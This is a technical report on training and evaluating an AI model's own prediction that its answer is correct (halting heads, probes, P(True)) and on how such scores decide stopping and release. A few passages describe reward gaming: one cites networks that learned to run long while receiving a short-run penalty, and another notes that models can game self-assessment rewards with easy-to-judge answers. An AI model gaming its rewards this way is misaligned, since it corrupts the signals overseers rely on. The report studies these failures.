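# Trusting a model's own prediction that its answer is correct, when that prediction controls computation and output

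## What a correctness score is and what it decides

A correctness score is an AI system's estimate of the probability that one of its own answers is right. Some systems only display the score. Others compare it with a preset value or with other scores, and use the result to determine whether the model keeps computing, which answer it returns, or whether anyone sees an answer at all.

For example, a small neural network might solve a sudoku by filling in the whole grid, then repeatedly running the same layers to revise it. After each pass, a tiny component reads the network's internal state and outputs a correctness score. The score stays below 0.1 for five passes, then rises to 0.97 on the sixth. The designer has set the acceptance threshold, the score at which the system accepts an answer, at 0.95. The loop therefore ends, and the system gives the user the sixth grid without ever checking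 it against the rules of sudoku.

The example is invented, but such networks exist. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 27 million parameters. It is recursive, meaning that it applies the same layers repeatedly to refine an internal state and an answer. *Less is More* (2025) cut the design down to the Tiny Recursive Model. Both models have a component that researchers call a Q head or halting head, which this report calls a correctness head. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) plotted this head's output pass by pass. On some puzzles, the score stayed low for a long stretch, then jumped at the step where the grid became correct. On others, the score and the grid's accuracy both stayed low to the end.

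### Three decisions

In the sudoku example, one score decided both when to stop and whether to release the grid. It helps to treat these decisions separately because they place different requirements on the score.

Whether to stop depends on how likely the current answer is to be correct and on how much more computation would change that. Stopping at a score of 0.3 is reasonable if ten more passes would leave it at 0.3, but stopping at 0.9 is premature if the next pass usually gives 0.99. Wang and colleagues' head therefore has two outputs, one for halting and one for continuing. In training, the reward for halting is 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the halting output estimates the probability that the current answer is right. The model stops when the halting output exceeds the continuing output. A fixed threshold such as 0.95 does not account for the benefit of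 continuing.

The score can also choose among candidates. Sghaier and colleagues ran the Tiny Recursive Model 100 times on each puzzle, with random noise in its internal state, and returned the grid with the highest score. Accuracy on held-out puzzles rose from 80.0% to 94.6%. Only the order of the scores matters here, so subtracting 0.2 from all of them would not change which grid is returned. Stopping time can also rank candidates. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), a researcher named Dillon reached 97% on a hard sudoku collection by running several networks and taking the answer from the first to halt.

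Another decision is whether to release an answer or withhold it, and perhaps pass the case to a person or a stronger model. The level of the score matters here, because whoever sets the threshold wants to know how many of the released answers will be wrong. A system can make the first decision without making this one. For example, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model outputs whatever grid it has when it reaches its maximum number of rounds, however low the score.

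### Where the score comes from

The designer can train a head together with the model. Each time the model produces an answer in training, the program compares it with the known solution and pushes the head's output toward 1 if they match and toward 0 if they don't. The Q heads above are trained this way.

A probe does the same job without changing the model's weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied open reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps and often reach several provisional answers. They recorded the model's internal activations at each provisional answer and trained a small classifier, the probe, to predict whether the answer was right. In many cases a single weighted sum of the activations was enough. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's score was high enough cut token use (tokens are word fragments) by up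 to 24% without loss of accuracy.

A language model can score its own answer without further training. The developer shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next word. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) named this probability P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Computing it requires access to the model's word probabilities, which vendors do not always provide. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to drop requests for these probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra.

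The last source is the model's stated confidence, obtained by asking it how sure it is, from 0 to 100, and using the reply as the score. Anyone can do this with any chatbot, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which methods with access to a model's internals tended to do better. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* (Phalod, 2026) cites studies in which the reliability of stated confidence depended strongly on how the researchers phrased the request.

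All four need an answer to judge. A forecast made before any answer exists is a different quantity, though people easily confuse the two. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train models to decide whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. Such a forecast can save the compute a failed attempt would use, but it can't be used to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

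### Measuring a score

An answer is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.97 can hardly be tested on one answer alone. Testing requires a batch of answers already checked for correctness. Here is an invented batch of ten answers, six right and four wrong, scored by three methods, A, B and C.

| Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
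| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 6 | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 7 | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 8 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 9 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 10 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 |

Scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be right. Method A is calibrated because four of the five answers it scored 0.8 are right, as are two of the five it scored 0.4. Method B is also calibrated, since it scored every answer 0.6 and 60% of them are right. Method C is badly calibrated, since it scored four answers 0.85 and all four are wrong.

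Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes this in one number. The answers are grouped into bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's average score and its share of right answers, with each bin weighted by its size. A and B have an ECE of 0. For C the gaps are 0.05 in the upper bin and 0.85 in the lower, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. In these examples each distinct score has its own bin. Real scores vary continuously, so the evaluator has to choose the bins. Kadavath and colleagues used ten, with equal numbers of predictions in each.

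Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under A, the right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. Under B, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Under C, the right answer has the higher score in all 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 1, the maximum.

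The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the correctness score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a method that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. A gets 0.20, B gets 0.24 and C gets 0.29. The method that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones therefore gets a worse Brier score than the one that cannot separate them at all.

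Once a threshold is set, coverage is the share of cases in which the system accepts an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. With a threshold of 0.8 for method A, the system accepts answers 1 to 5, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. Answer 5 is a false acceptance, which is a wrong answer whose score reaches the threshold.

| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
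|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Coverage, threshold 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Selective risk, threshold 0.8 | 20% | none accepted | 40% |
| Coverage, threshold 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Selective risk, threshold 0.9 | none accepted | none accepted | 0% |

B is calibrated but useless for ranking, so any threshold makes the system accept either everything or nothing. C ranks perfectly but is miscalibrated, and its value depends on whether the operator knows that. An operator who takes 0.85 at face value and sets the threshold at 0.8 releases all four errors, while one who has seen labelled data sets it at 0.9 and releases none. C is also easy to repair by relabelling the scores and keeping their order. Relabelling can't fix B, because its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong.

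Real scores can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues tested probes across datasets on one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on logic questions ranked answers to AIME problems (competition mathematics) about as well as a probe trained on AIME itself (AUROC 0.81 against 0.80), but its ECE was 0.31 against 0.10. A probe trained on grade-school arithmetic and applied to the logic questions had a tolerable ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.56, which is close to method B.

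### Checks from inside and outside

A test suite runs the program that a model wrote, and a proof checker goes through a proof line by line. Neither uses the model's internal state, so a misunderstanding in the model cannot carry over into the verdict. However, tests miss the inputs nobody thought of, and a proof checker does not check whether the theorem as written is the one somebody wanted. A correctness score is weaker because it comes from the same weights as the answer, and often from the same internal state, so it can miss an error for the same reason the model made it. If the model has misread the question, the head that produces the score works from a state based on that misreading. This becomes a safety problem when the score is the only safeguard.

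How often this happens is less clear. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing* (2026) reports that some of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's fixed points, states that further passes leave unchanged, correspond to false solutions. The model tends to stay at the first fixed point it reaches, so a settled state does not guarantee a right answer. But over 100 validation puzzles, Sghaier and colleagues found that the head's average score ended near 1 on runs that finished right and near 0 on runs that finished wrong. So on puzzles like those in training, the head usually gave a low score when the model was stuck on a wrong answer, though an average can hide exceptions.

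Self-checking works less well on questions about popular misconceptions. Phalod measured P(True) for five open language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning and knowledge questions, and on TruthfulQA, which targets things that people commonly get wrong. For Qwen-7B, the AUROC was 0.886 on ARC-Challenge and 0.667 on TruthfulQA. For the much smaller TinyLlama, it was 0.363 on TruthfulQA, which is below chance, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. This would happen if a model relied on the same false belief to answer the question and to judge its answer. But Phalod does not present the comparison between the two sets as a clean test of causes, and for a distilled DeepSeek model, self-checking did worse than a simple likelihood score on both sets, so misconceptions cannot fully explain that model's results.

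A short program could have checked the sudoku grid. Puzzles are popular in this research largely because correct labels are easy to produce. A correctness score is useful where no outside check exists, or where running one on every answer would take too many resources.

### Early history

Letting a classifier decline to answer goes back at least to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derived an optimum rule for rejecting cases in pattern recognition and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version of the problem that assigns a penalty to refusing, in which the system refuses when answering would carry a higher average penalty.

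The stopping decision has a separate origin. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) gave a recurrent network an extra halting unit. The unit's outputs were added up after each internal step, and computation on that input ended when the total reached 0.99. The unit was trained on the task error plus a penalty for computation time, with no signal for whether an answer was right, and the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to the size of the penalty. One test was to determine whether a list of up to 64 values held an odd number of ones. Networks without the unit got almost 40% wrong, where guessing gets 50%, while networks with the unit and a small enough penalty had an average error below 5%. Graves also reported that when the penalty was based on expected time, networks learned to run for many steps while receiving the penalty for a short run. The recursive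 models of 2025 kept the name "adaptive computation time", but their halting signal was trained on correctness.

Research on these scores in language models largely starts with Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, small by present standards. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. On open questions, P(True) separated right from wrong answers, and did so better when the model first saw several of its own alternative attempts. The team also trained a head to output P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model would answer a given question correctly. The head generalized only partly to new kinds of task, and its calibration on them was poor. They also cautioned that the head may be learning how hard a question is in general and little about that specific model, a doubt that applies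 to later heads too.

### What is public about commercial models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that their models vary how long they reason. Anthropic writes in *Steering thinking* that Claude "decides for itself whether to think and how much". Customers can set an effort level, which Anthropic calls soft guidance, or ask for more or less thinking in the prompt. OpenAI offers effort settings from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and says that within a setting its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes "dynamic thinking" as the default for Gemini 3 models, with a level that customers can lower. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, describe that level as controlling the maximum depth of thinking.

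None of the three companies says in these documents what makes the model stop. It could be a correctness head, or the model could have learned when to stop during training, without a separate score. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more model work for each answer, but the company does not say there whether a score picks among several attempts. The closest disclosure is about an earlier system. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. It lists "measured correctness" among the signals used to train the router, along with user preferences and users' own switches between models. The router chose a model before any answer existed, so its output was a prediction about the request. For current models, OpenAI gives customers the number of reasoning tokens but withholds the raw reasoning, so they cannot see why the model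 stopped.

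## Training a model to predict its own correctness

Anyone training a correctness head has to decide what it should predict, which part of the model it takes input from, and whether to train the rest of the model at the same time. The choice of prediction matters most. Two heads with identical layers and inputs can make the same model stop computing at different points if they were trained on different labels.

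### Three possible labels

Training pushes the head's output toward a label. For the Tiny Recursive Model's head and Zhang and colleagues' probe, the label indicates whether the current answer is correct. A designer can instead label each state by whether more computation would improve the answer, or by whether the current answer matches the one the model would eventually give. ESTAR, a method for ending a language model's reasoning early, uses a consistency measure of the last kind.

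Here is an invented run in which the right answer is 42 and the model may use at most four passes.

| Pass | Model's answer | Right now? | Would more passes improve it? | Same as final answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | no | no | no |
| 2 | 36 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | 36 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | 36 | no | no | yes |

Suppose each label has a head that predicts it perfectly. Only the correctness head gives the system a reason to withhold its answer, because its score stays at 0 while the loop runs all four passes. The improvement head ends the loop after pass 1, because no later pass improves the answer, and the system returns 17. The consistency head ends the loop after pass 2, and the system returns 36, the same wrong answer as the full run with half as many passes.

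If the model's answers had been 17, 42, 36 and 36, the correctness and improvement heads would both have stopped at pass 2 with the right answer, 42. The consistency head would have waited for pass 3 and returned 36. A perfect consistency head always returns the same answer as the full run, even when that answer is wrong. But its training data is easier to collect, because the developer only has to run the model to the end and compare its answers, without knowing the correct ones.

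The improvement label suits a designer who mainly wants to save computation. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) describes a recursive network, the Thinker, that works out a solution for an image generator to draw. Its halting head ends the recursion when it predicts that another step would not improve the solution. On a sudoku task with handwritten digits, this cut the Thinker's training time from 72 hours to 26. Training iterations ran at nearly the same speed (0.85 per second without the head, 0.81 with it), so the saving came from running fewer recursive steps. But a "stop" from such a head can mean either that the answer is finished or that more steps would not fix it, so it is not enough to decide whether to release the answer.

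*RecurTrace* (2026) applies a similar label to a looped language model. Its head is a single linear layer that outputs the probability that the model should continue. The designers trained the head at depths of 1, 2, 4 and 6 loops, comparing depths by the model's average loss on the answer tokens. With this head, the model answered 1,366 of 2,400 questions correctly, against 1,313 for the best fixed depth at the same average compute, a gain of 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.6). The designers also required at least two loops so that the head could not learn to always stop after one.

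### Where the head reads

In the two recursive puzzle models, the head is one linear layer that reads the first position of the network's high-level state. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) reports that the head has 1,026 parameters, in a model that can have 27 million. Each of the head's two outputs uses 512 weights and one constant.

The head predicts the quality of the whole grid from the first position, even though that position may not correspond to a cell. In a lightly edited copy of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's code on Hugging Face, the program can put an extra embedding, a learned vector that identifies the puzzle, in front of the cells. The head then reads the embedding's position, which the layer that outputs the answer skips. That position can carry information about the grid only because the network's layers mix information across positions.

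The Tiny Recursive Model keeps two states, one for its current answer and one for intermediate work. The head that predicts whether the answer is correct takes only the answer state as input, so signs of a problem in the intermediate work can't affect its prediction until an update carries them into the answer state.

A probe can read from many more places in a language model, since every layer has a state at every token. Zhang and colleagues used the last layer at the last token of the passage containing a provisional answer. They also tried earlier positions, with an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. At its best, the probe classified 79% of answers correctly. Its accuracy was 14 points lower when it read the state 10% of the way through the passage, 10 points lower at halfway and 5 points lower at 95%. Much of the signal was therefore present before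 the model had written the answer. Some of it may reflect how hard the question is, a doubt Kadavath and colleagues also raised about their own head.

### Heads trained together with the model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model runs in segments. Each segment is one full forward pass that starts from the final state of the previous segment. After each segment, the head outputs one value for halting and one for continuing, both between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues train these values with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the eventual reward of each available action.

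The target for the halting value is whether the answer is right. The target for the continuing value is the larger of the two values the head outputs after the next segment. At the maximum number of segments, this target is the next halting value, since the model could not continue again.

For example, suppose the grid is wrong after segment 3. The program sets the halting target to 0 and runs segment 4, after which the head outputs 0.7 for halting and 0.6 for continuing. The continuing target for segment 3 is then 0.7. Training lowers the halting value and moves the continuing value toward 0.7, so the model will tend to continue in similar states.

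These targets do not penalize computation. If the model has solved a puzzle and keeps the solution, halting now and halting later both earn a reward of 1, so the two ideal values are equal. The model stops when its estimated value of halting exceeds that of continuing, so in this case the decision depends on small errors in the estimates. Yet Wang and colleagues report that adaptive stopping used far fewer segments than a fixed budget, with comparable accuracy. This is probably because the estimated value of continuing rises more slowly. In the code, both estimates start at about 0.007, but the halting estimate is trained directly on whether answers are correct, while the continuing estimate is trained only on the head's other estimates.

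The head must also be trained on examples from after the point where the model would normally stop. In the configuration on Hugging Face, 10% of the draws impose a random minimum of 2 to 16 segments, so some runs continue after the halting value exceeds the value for continuing.

*Less is More* removed the continuing value from the Tiny Recursive Model. This eliminated the second forward pass that the older design needs in every training update to compute the continuing target. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, accuracy was 86.1% with the continuing value and 87.4% without it, a difference that the paper describes as not significant.

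The remaining loss at each step has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy(answer, solution) + binary cross-entropy(score, whole answer right?)

The first part of the loss penalizes the model for giving low probability to the correct digit in each cell. The second part trains the head that produces the correctness score q. Its penalty is −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. A sudoku grid with 80 of its 81 cells right counts as wrong, so the head's label is 0.

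Binary cross-entropy is lowest on average when the predicted probability of being correct equals the actual share of correct answers. If 80% of the answers given in a certain kind of state are right, the average penalty is 0.50 at a score of 0.8, compared with 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.93 at 0.99. A head that minimized this loss perfectly would therefore be calibrated, at least on the cases it was trained on.

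Those cases differ from the ones the head scores at test time. The model is learning to solve the training puzzles, so it probably gets them right more often than new ones, and the head may learn to score answers too high. The states also differ. In the Tiny Recursive Model's published pseudocode, training moves on to a new puzzle once the score exceeds 0.5. On Sudoku-Extreme, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model used fewer than 2 of its 16 permitted steps on average in training. At test time, both models normally run all 16 steps, so the Tiny Recursive Model's head has to score states past the point where training would have stopped.

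Corbett, Sood and colleagues (2026) note in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* that the guarantee holds for a perfect optimum over the training distribution, which actual training may not reach. They found the Tiny Recursive Model's head useful for picking out good runs on Sudoku-Extreme. On Maze-Hard, a set of large mazes, the same kind of head gave scores too similar to help. The training recipe alone is therefore not evidence that a particular head works.

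### Does training the head change the model?

During training, a program computes the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The gradient passes backward through every layer that contributed to the loss, unless the programmer "detaches" a value to block it. If the programmer detaches the head's input, the correctness loss trains only the head. Otherwise, learning to predict correctness also changes the network that produces the answers.

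Published descriptions differ on whether the path is cut. Corbett and colleagues write that the Tiny Recursive Model's head is trained under "detached" supervision, which suggests that it is. Sghaier and colleagues, who include the model's inventor, describe the head as trained jointly with the rest of the network. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, likewise describe training the older model as minimizing the combined loss over the networks' parameters.

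The gradient does reach the main network. In the Tiny Recursive Model's pseudocode, the head takes the answer state as input before the program detaches it. The program then backpropagates the sum of the two losses, and uses the detached copy only to start the next supervision step. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's code on Hugging Face does the same. Corbett and colleagues may have been referring to the label, which carries no gradient because the program computes it from the finished answer. Elsewhere they too call the head "jointly pre-trained".

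However, the gradient covers only part of the run. In the Tiny Recursive Model, it covers the last complete cycle of updates within a step, and in the older model, it covers only the last update of each of the two modules.

The effect of the head's loss on the answers is harder to establish. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) compared a weight of 0.5 on this loss with a weight of 0 while adapting models to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. When the researchers adapted the full model to one puzzle at a time, it generally did better without the head's loss and fitted the answers more closely. When they fine-tuned on many puzzles jointly, keeping the loss usually helped. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss's gradient, because adaptive halting stayed on in both settings and removing the loss could also have changed how long the model trained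 on each example.

A developer can keep the head's training from changing the answers by detaching the state before the head reads it, or by training the head in a separate stage. *RecurTrace* takes the second approach, first training the loop and memory modules, then freezing everything except the halting head. Joint training gives up this separation, but it allows the network to arrange its internal state so that correctness is easier to read.

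### Probes on frozen models

A probe takes the separate stage to its conclusion, since it can be fitted long after someone else has finished training the model. Zhang and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. They ran an open reasoning model on up to 1,000 training questions per dataset and kept its reasoning traces.
2. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively", which tends to mark a new line of reasoning.
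3. A second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the provisional answer from each chunk and compared it with the known answer. Chunks without an answer joined the closest chunk that had one.
4. For each chunk, they recorded the reasoning model's last-layer state at the last token, together with the label "right" or "wrong".
5. They trained many small two-layer networks on these pairs. From the ten with the best validation accuracy, they kept the one with the fewest parameters, which was often the plain weighted sum mentioned earlier.

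One question yields several labelled answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 1,000 MATH questions gave 6,259 labelled chunks, about 77% of them correct, and 922 AIME questions gave 7,158 chunks, about 35% of them correct.

Zhang and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the collected chunks for validation. Chunks from the same question can therefore appear in both the training and validation sets, which favours probes that recognize the question. The published test figures avoid this problem because the test questions are separate, but splitting by question would be safer for choosing the probe.

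Because right and wrong answers were unequal in number, the loss multiplies the penalty on right answers by a factor k, which is the ratio of wrong to right answers times a constant, α, that the researchers tuned. If a share p of similar answers are right, the score that minimizes this loss is kp / (kp + 1 − p), which equals p only when k is 1. With 77% right answers, the ratio is 0.30, so if α were 1, an answer with a 77% chance of being right would get a score of 0.50. An α of about 3.3 would undo this distortion. The researchers selected probes by accuracy, so the procedure doesn't guarantee calibration, and they had to measure it.

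They trained a separate probe for each of six reasoning models on each of four datasets. Five of the models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on reasoning that it generated. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the six models when each probe was evaluated on test questions from the dataset it was trained on. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems, and KnowLogic contains multiple-choice logic questions.

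| Dataset | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| MATH | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| AIME | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| KnowLogic | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.23 |

Zhang and colleagues summarize the calibration error as below 0.1, which is true of 18 of the 24 results. Three others are at 0.10 and three are higher. Most of the weak results are on AIME, where the test data for the five distilled models came from only 25 to 30 questions each. With so few questions, the true errors there could be noticeably lower or higher.

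On KnowLogic, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has an error of 0.07, but its AUROC is 0.67, below the minimum of 0.7 that the paper reports for all probes. Its Brier score is 0.23. The model gets about 44% of the answers in that dataset right, and predicting 0.44 for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.25, so the probe is only slightly better than using the model's average accuracy.

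Zhang and colleagues also used MATH to compare the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning. The probe on the instruct model was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it was worse calibrated. The researchers suggest that training on long chains of reasoning strengthens the signal. However, the two models also wrote different answers, so the comparison does not prove that the training caused the difference.

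Gnosis also predicts correctness, but it has far more parameters than a linear probe. It adds about 5 million, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, though it is still tiny relative to the model. It reads hidden states and attention patterns, which record how strongly each token attends to the others. The attention patterns could help when the evidence of a mistake lies in how the model used earlier text and has left little trace in the final hidden state. The extra parameters also make it easier to overfit the training questions, so a fair test would compare Gnosis with a linear probe trained on the same answers.

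### Self-assessment in words

A model can also learn to write its assessment in its reply. Ordinary backpropagation cannot pass gradients through the choice of a word, so developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer and an assessment, a program checks the answer, and training makes assessments that received high rewards more likely.

SVR trains the model to write a verdict on its answer and a confidence. A system has to combine the two into one score before comparing it with a threshold. If the confidence refers to the verdict, "wrong, 0.9" means a correctness score of 0.1. A program that read only the number would accept the answers that the model was most confident were wrong.

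The reward determines what the correctness score means. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For answers that are right 80% of the time, a model earns 0.84 on average if it always writes 0.8, and 0.80 if it always writes 1. A reward for the verdict alone would give the model no reason to distinguish 0.8 from 1. A model can also game some rewards, for instance by giving answers that are easy to judge.

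*Learning to Self-Verify* also trains the model to check its own answers. Unlike fitting a probe, this training changes the weights that produce the answers, so a developer has to measure the accuracy of the answers again, as well as the quality of the checks.

### Cost, access and data

| | Jointly trained head | Probe on a frozen model | Trained self-assessment in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | Part of training the whole model, plus a second forward pass per update if the head has a continuing value | One run over the labelled questions, then a small fit | Reinforcement learning on the whole model |
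| Cost per score | Almost none | Almost none for a small probe | Extra generated tokens |
| Access for training | Weights and training code | Internal states, plus attention for Gnosis | Ability to update the weights |
| Access in use | Internal states | Internal states | Text only |
| Data | Correct answers to the training tasks | For Zhang and colleagues, up to 1,000 questions per dataset and several thousand labelled answers | Questions whose answers a program can check |
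| Effect on answers | Can change them | None until the score controls something | Can change them |

For a team that runs an open model, a linear probe is the easiest method to try, and it leaves the model unchanged. A jointly trained head makes more sense for a team already training a recursive model, because it adds only about a thousand parameters and shortens training. Customers who receive only text from a vendor's model can build neither. They can ask the model for its confidence, but they cannot train it to give a more accurate estimate unless the vendor offers fine-tuning.

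## Checking what the score measures

A correctness head can get a high AUROC on new questions without detecting errors. If a model gets most easy questions right and most hard ones wrong, a head that only recognizes hard questions will give most wrong answers low scores. Long answers and low-confidence answers are also wrong more often, so a head can learn to recognize length or low confidence instead. Difficulty, length and confidence therefore each need a separate test.

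### Recognizing hard questions

In an invented test, a model answers two questions five times each. For each question, the head gives all five answers the same score.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Score of every answer | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. In 16 pairs, the right answer is to the easy question and the wrong one is to the hard question, so the right answer has the higher score. In 8 pairs, both answers are to the same question and their scores tie. In the remaining pair, the wrong answer to the easy question has a higher score than the right answer to the hard one. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC across questions, which uses all the pairs, is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. The scores are also perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5,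 which is chance.

This head can't help with best-of-N selection, because all the candidates answer the same question and so get the same score. The system has to pick at random, and on the hard question it returns the right answer 20% of the time, although that answer is always among the five. The head does help decide which answers to release. A threshold of 0.5 accepts only the answers to the easy question, which cuts the error rate from 50% to 20%. Deciding when to stop requires a score that distinguishes both between questions and between answers to the same question, because one threshold applies to every question and the score also has to rise when a wrong answer to the current question becomes right.

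Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general relation:

across-question AUROC = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question, "within" is the AUROC on those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC on the rest. In the example, λ is 8/25 and the formula gives 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80. λ is tiny when the test has many questions. If each question has only one answer, λ is 0 and the test doesn't measure whether the head can choose between answers to the same question.

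Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured this for token confidence, which is how strongly a model favours its top choices for the next token. They tested five open models on AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, 99% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer came from different questions. Their best measure had an AUROC of 0.80 on these pairs and 0.58 on pairs from the same question. The overall AUROC was also 0.80, so it barely reflected the weakness within questions. Signs of a question's difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker signs of whether the answer was right were concentrated near the end.

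Probes on hidden states can have the same flaw. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. This score uses neither the answer's text nor the question's, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range Bulut cites for published probes. Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that reads the hidden state after only four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to compare.

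That probe reads a state long before any answer exists, so the result does not directly apply to a head that judges a finished answer. Bulut predicts, but did not test, that the same controls would substantially weaken the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose probe reads the state at provisional answers. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports that AUROC fell sharply when computed within questions, across several models and benchmarks.

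### Running the test

The evaluator should first split the data by question, so that information about a question cannot leak from training into testing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that such a leak inflated results in earlier versions of the same work.

Splitting the data by answer can distort a probe's results without much effect on the AUROC. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained the same probe with data split by problem and with data split by answer. In the split by answer, 98% of the validation answers shared a problem with a training answer. For their 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC hardly changed between splits (0.817 against 0.814), but the difference between the probe's miss rates for two types of failure rose from 0.04 to 0.09.

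Choosing the layer also requires questions separate from those used to report the score. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares several layers, picks the one with the highest AUROC, and reports that same AUROC, which tends to overstate the result. It does group its data by problem, and it subtracts each problem's average activation before fitting the probe, which removes much of the information the probe could use to identify the problem.

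Next come the baselines, which the evaluator fits on the same labels and the same split:

- the length of the answer
- token confidence, as the average and the minimum over the answer
- difficulty, from the benchmark's own rating, features of the question or the model's pass rate on it
- a classifier that reads only the visible text

The useful figure is how much the AUROC rises when the head's input is added to all of these. Combining them takes some care. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of simple features, and the simple features kept only about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" probe was in effect a probe on hidden states alone. Compressing only the hidden states fixed this.

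The pass rate can also mislead as a baseline for comparing answers to the same question. The evaluator scores each answer by the share of the *other* attempts that were right. Leaving out a right answer lowers that share, so every right answer scores below every wrong answer to the same question. The baseline's within-question AUROC is therefore exactly 0, and the proper reference for within-question comparisons is 0.5.

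As a further baseline, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes on one model's internal states to predict whether another model would be right. In mathematics, these outside probes matched probes on the model's own states for every model tested. On factual questions, they did so for two of the three models. When one model was right and the other wrong, probes on a model's own states had a modest advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics. This supports Kadavath and colleagues' doubt that heads trained to predict correctness learn much about the specific model.

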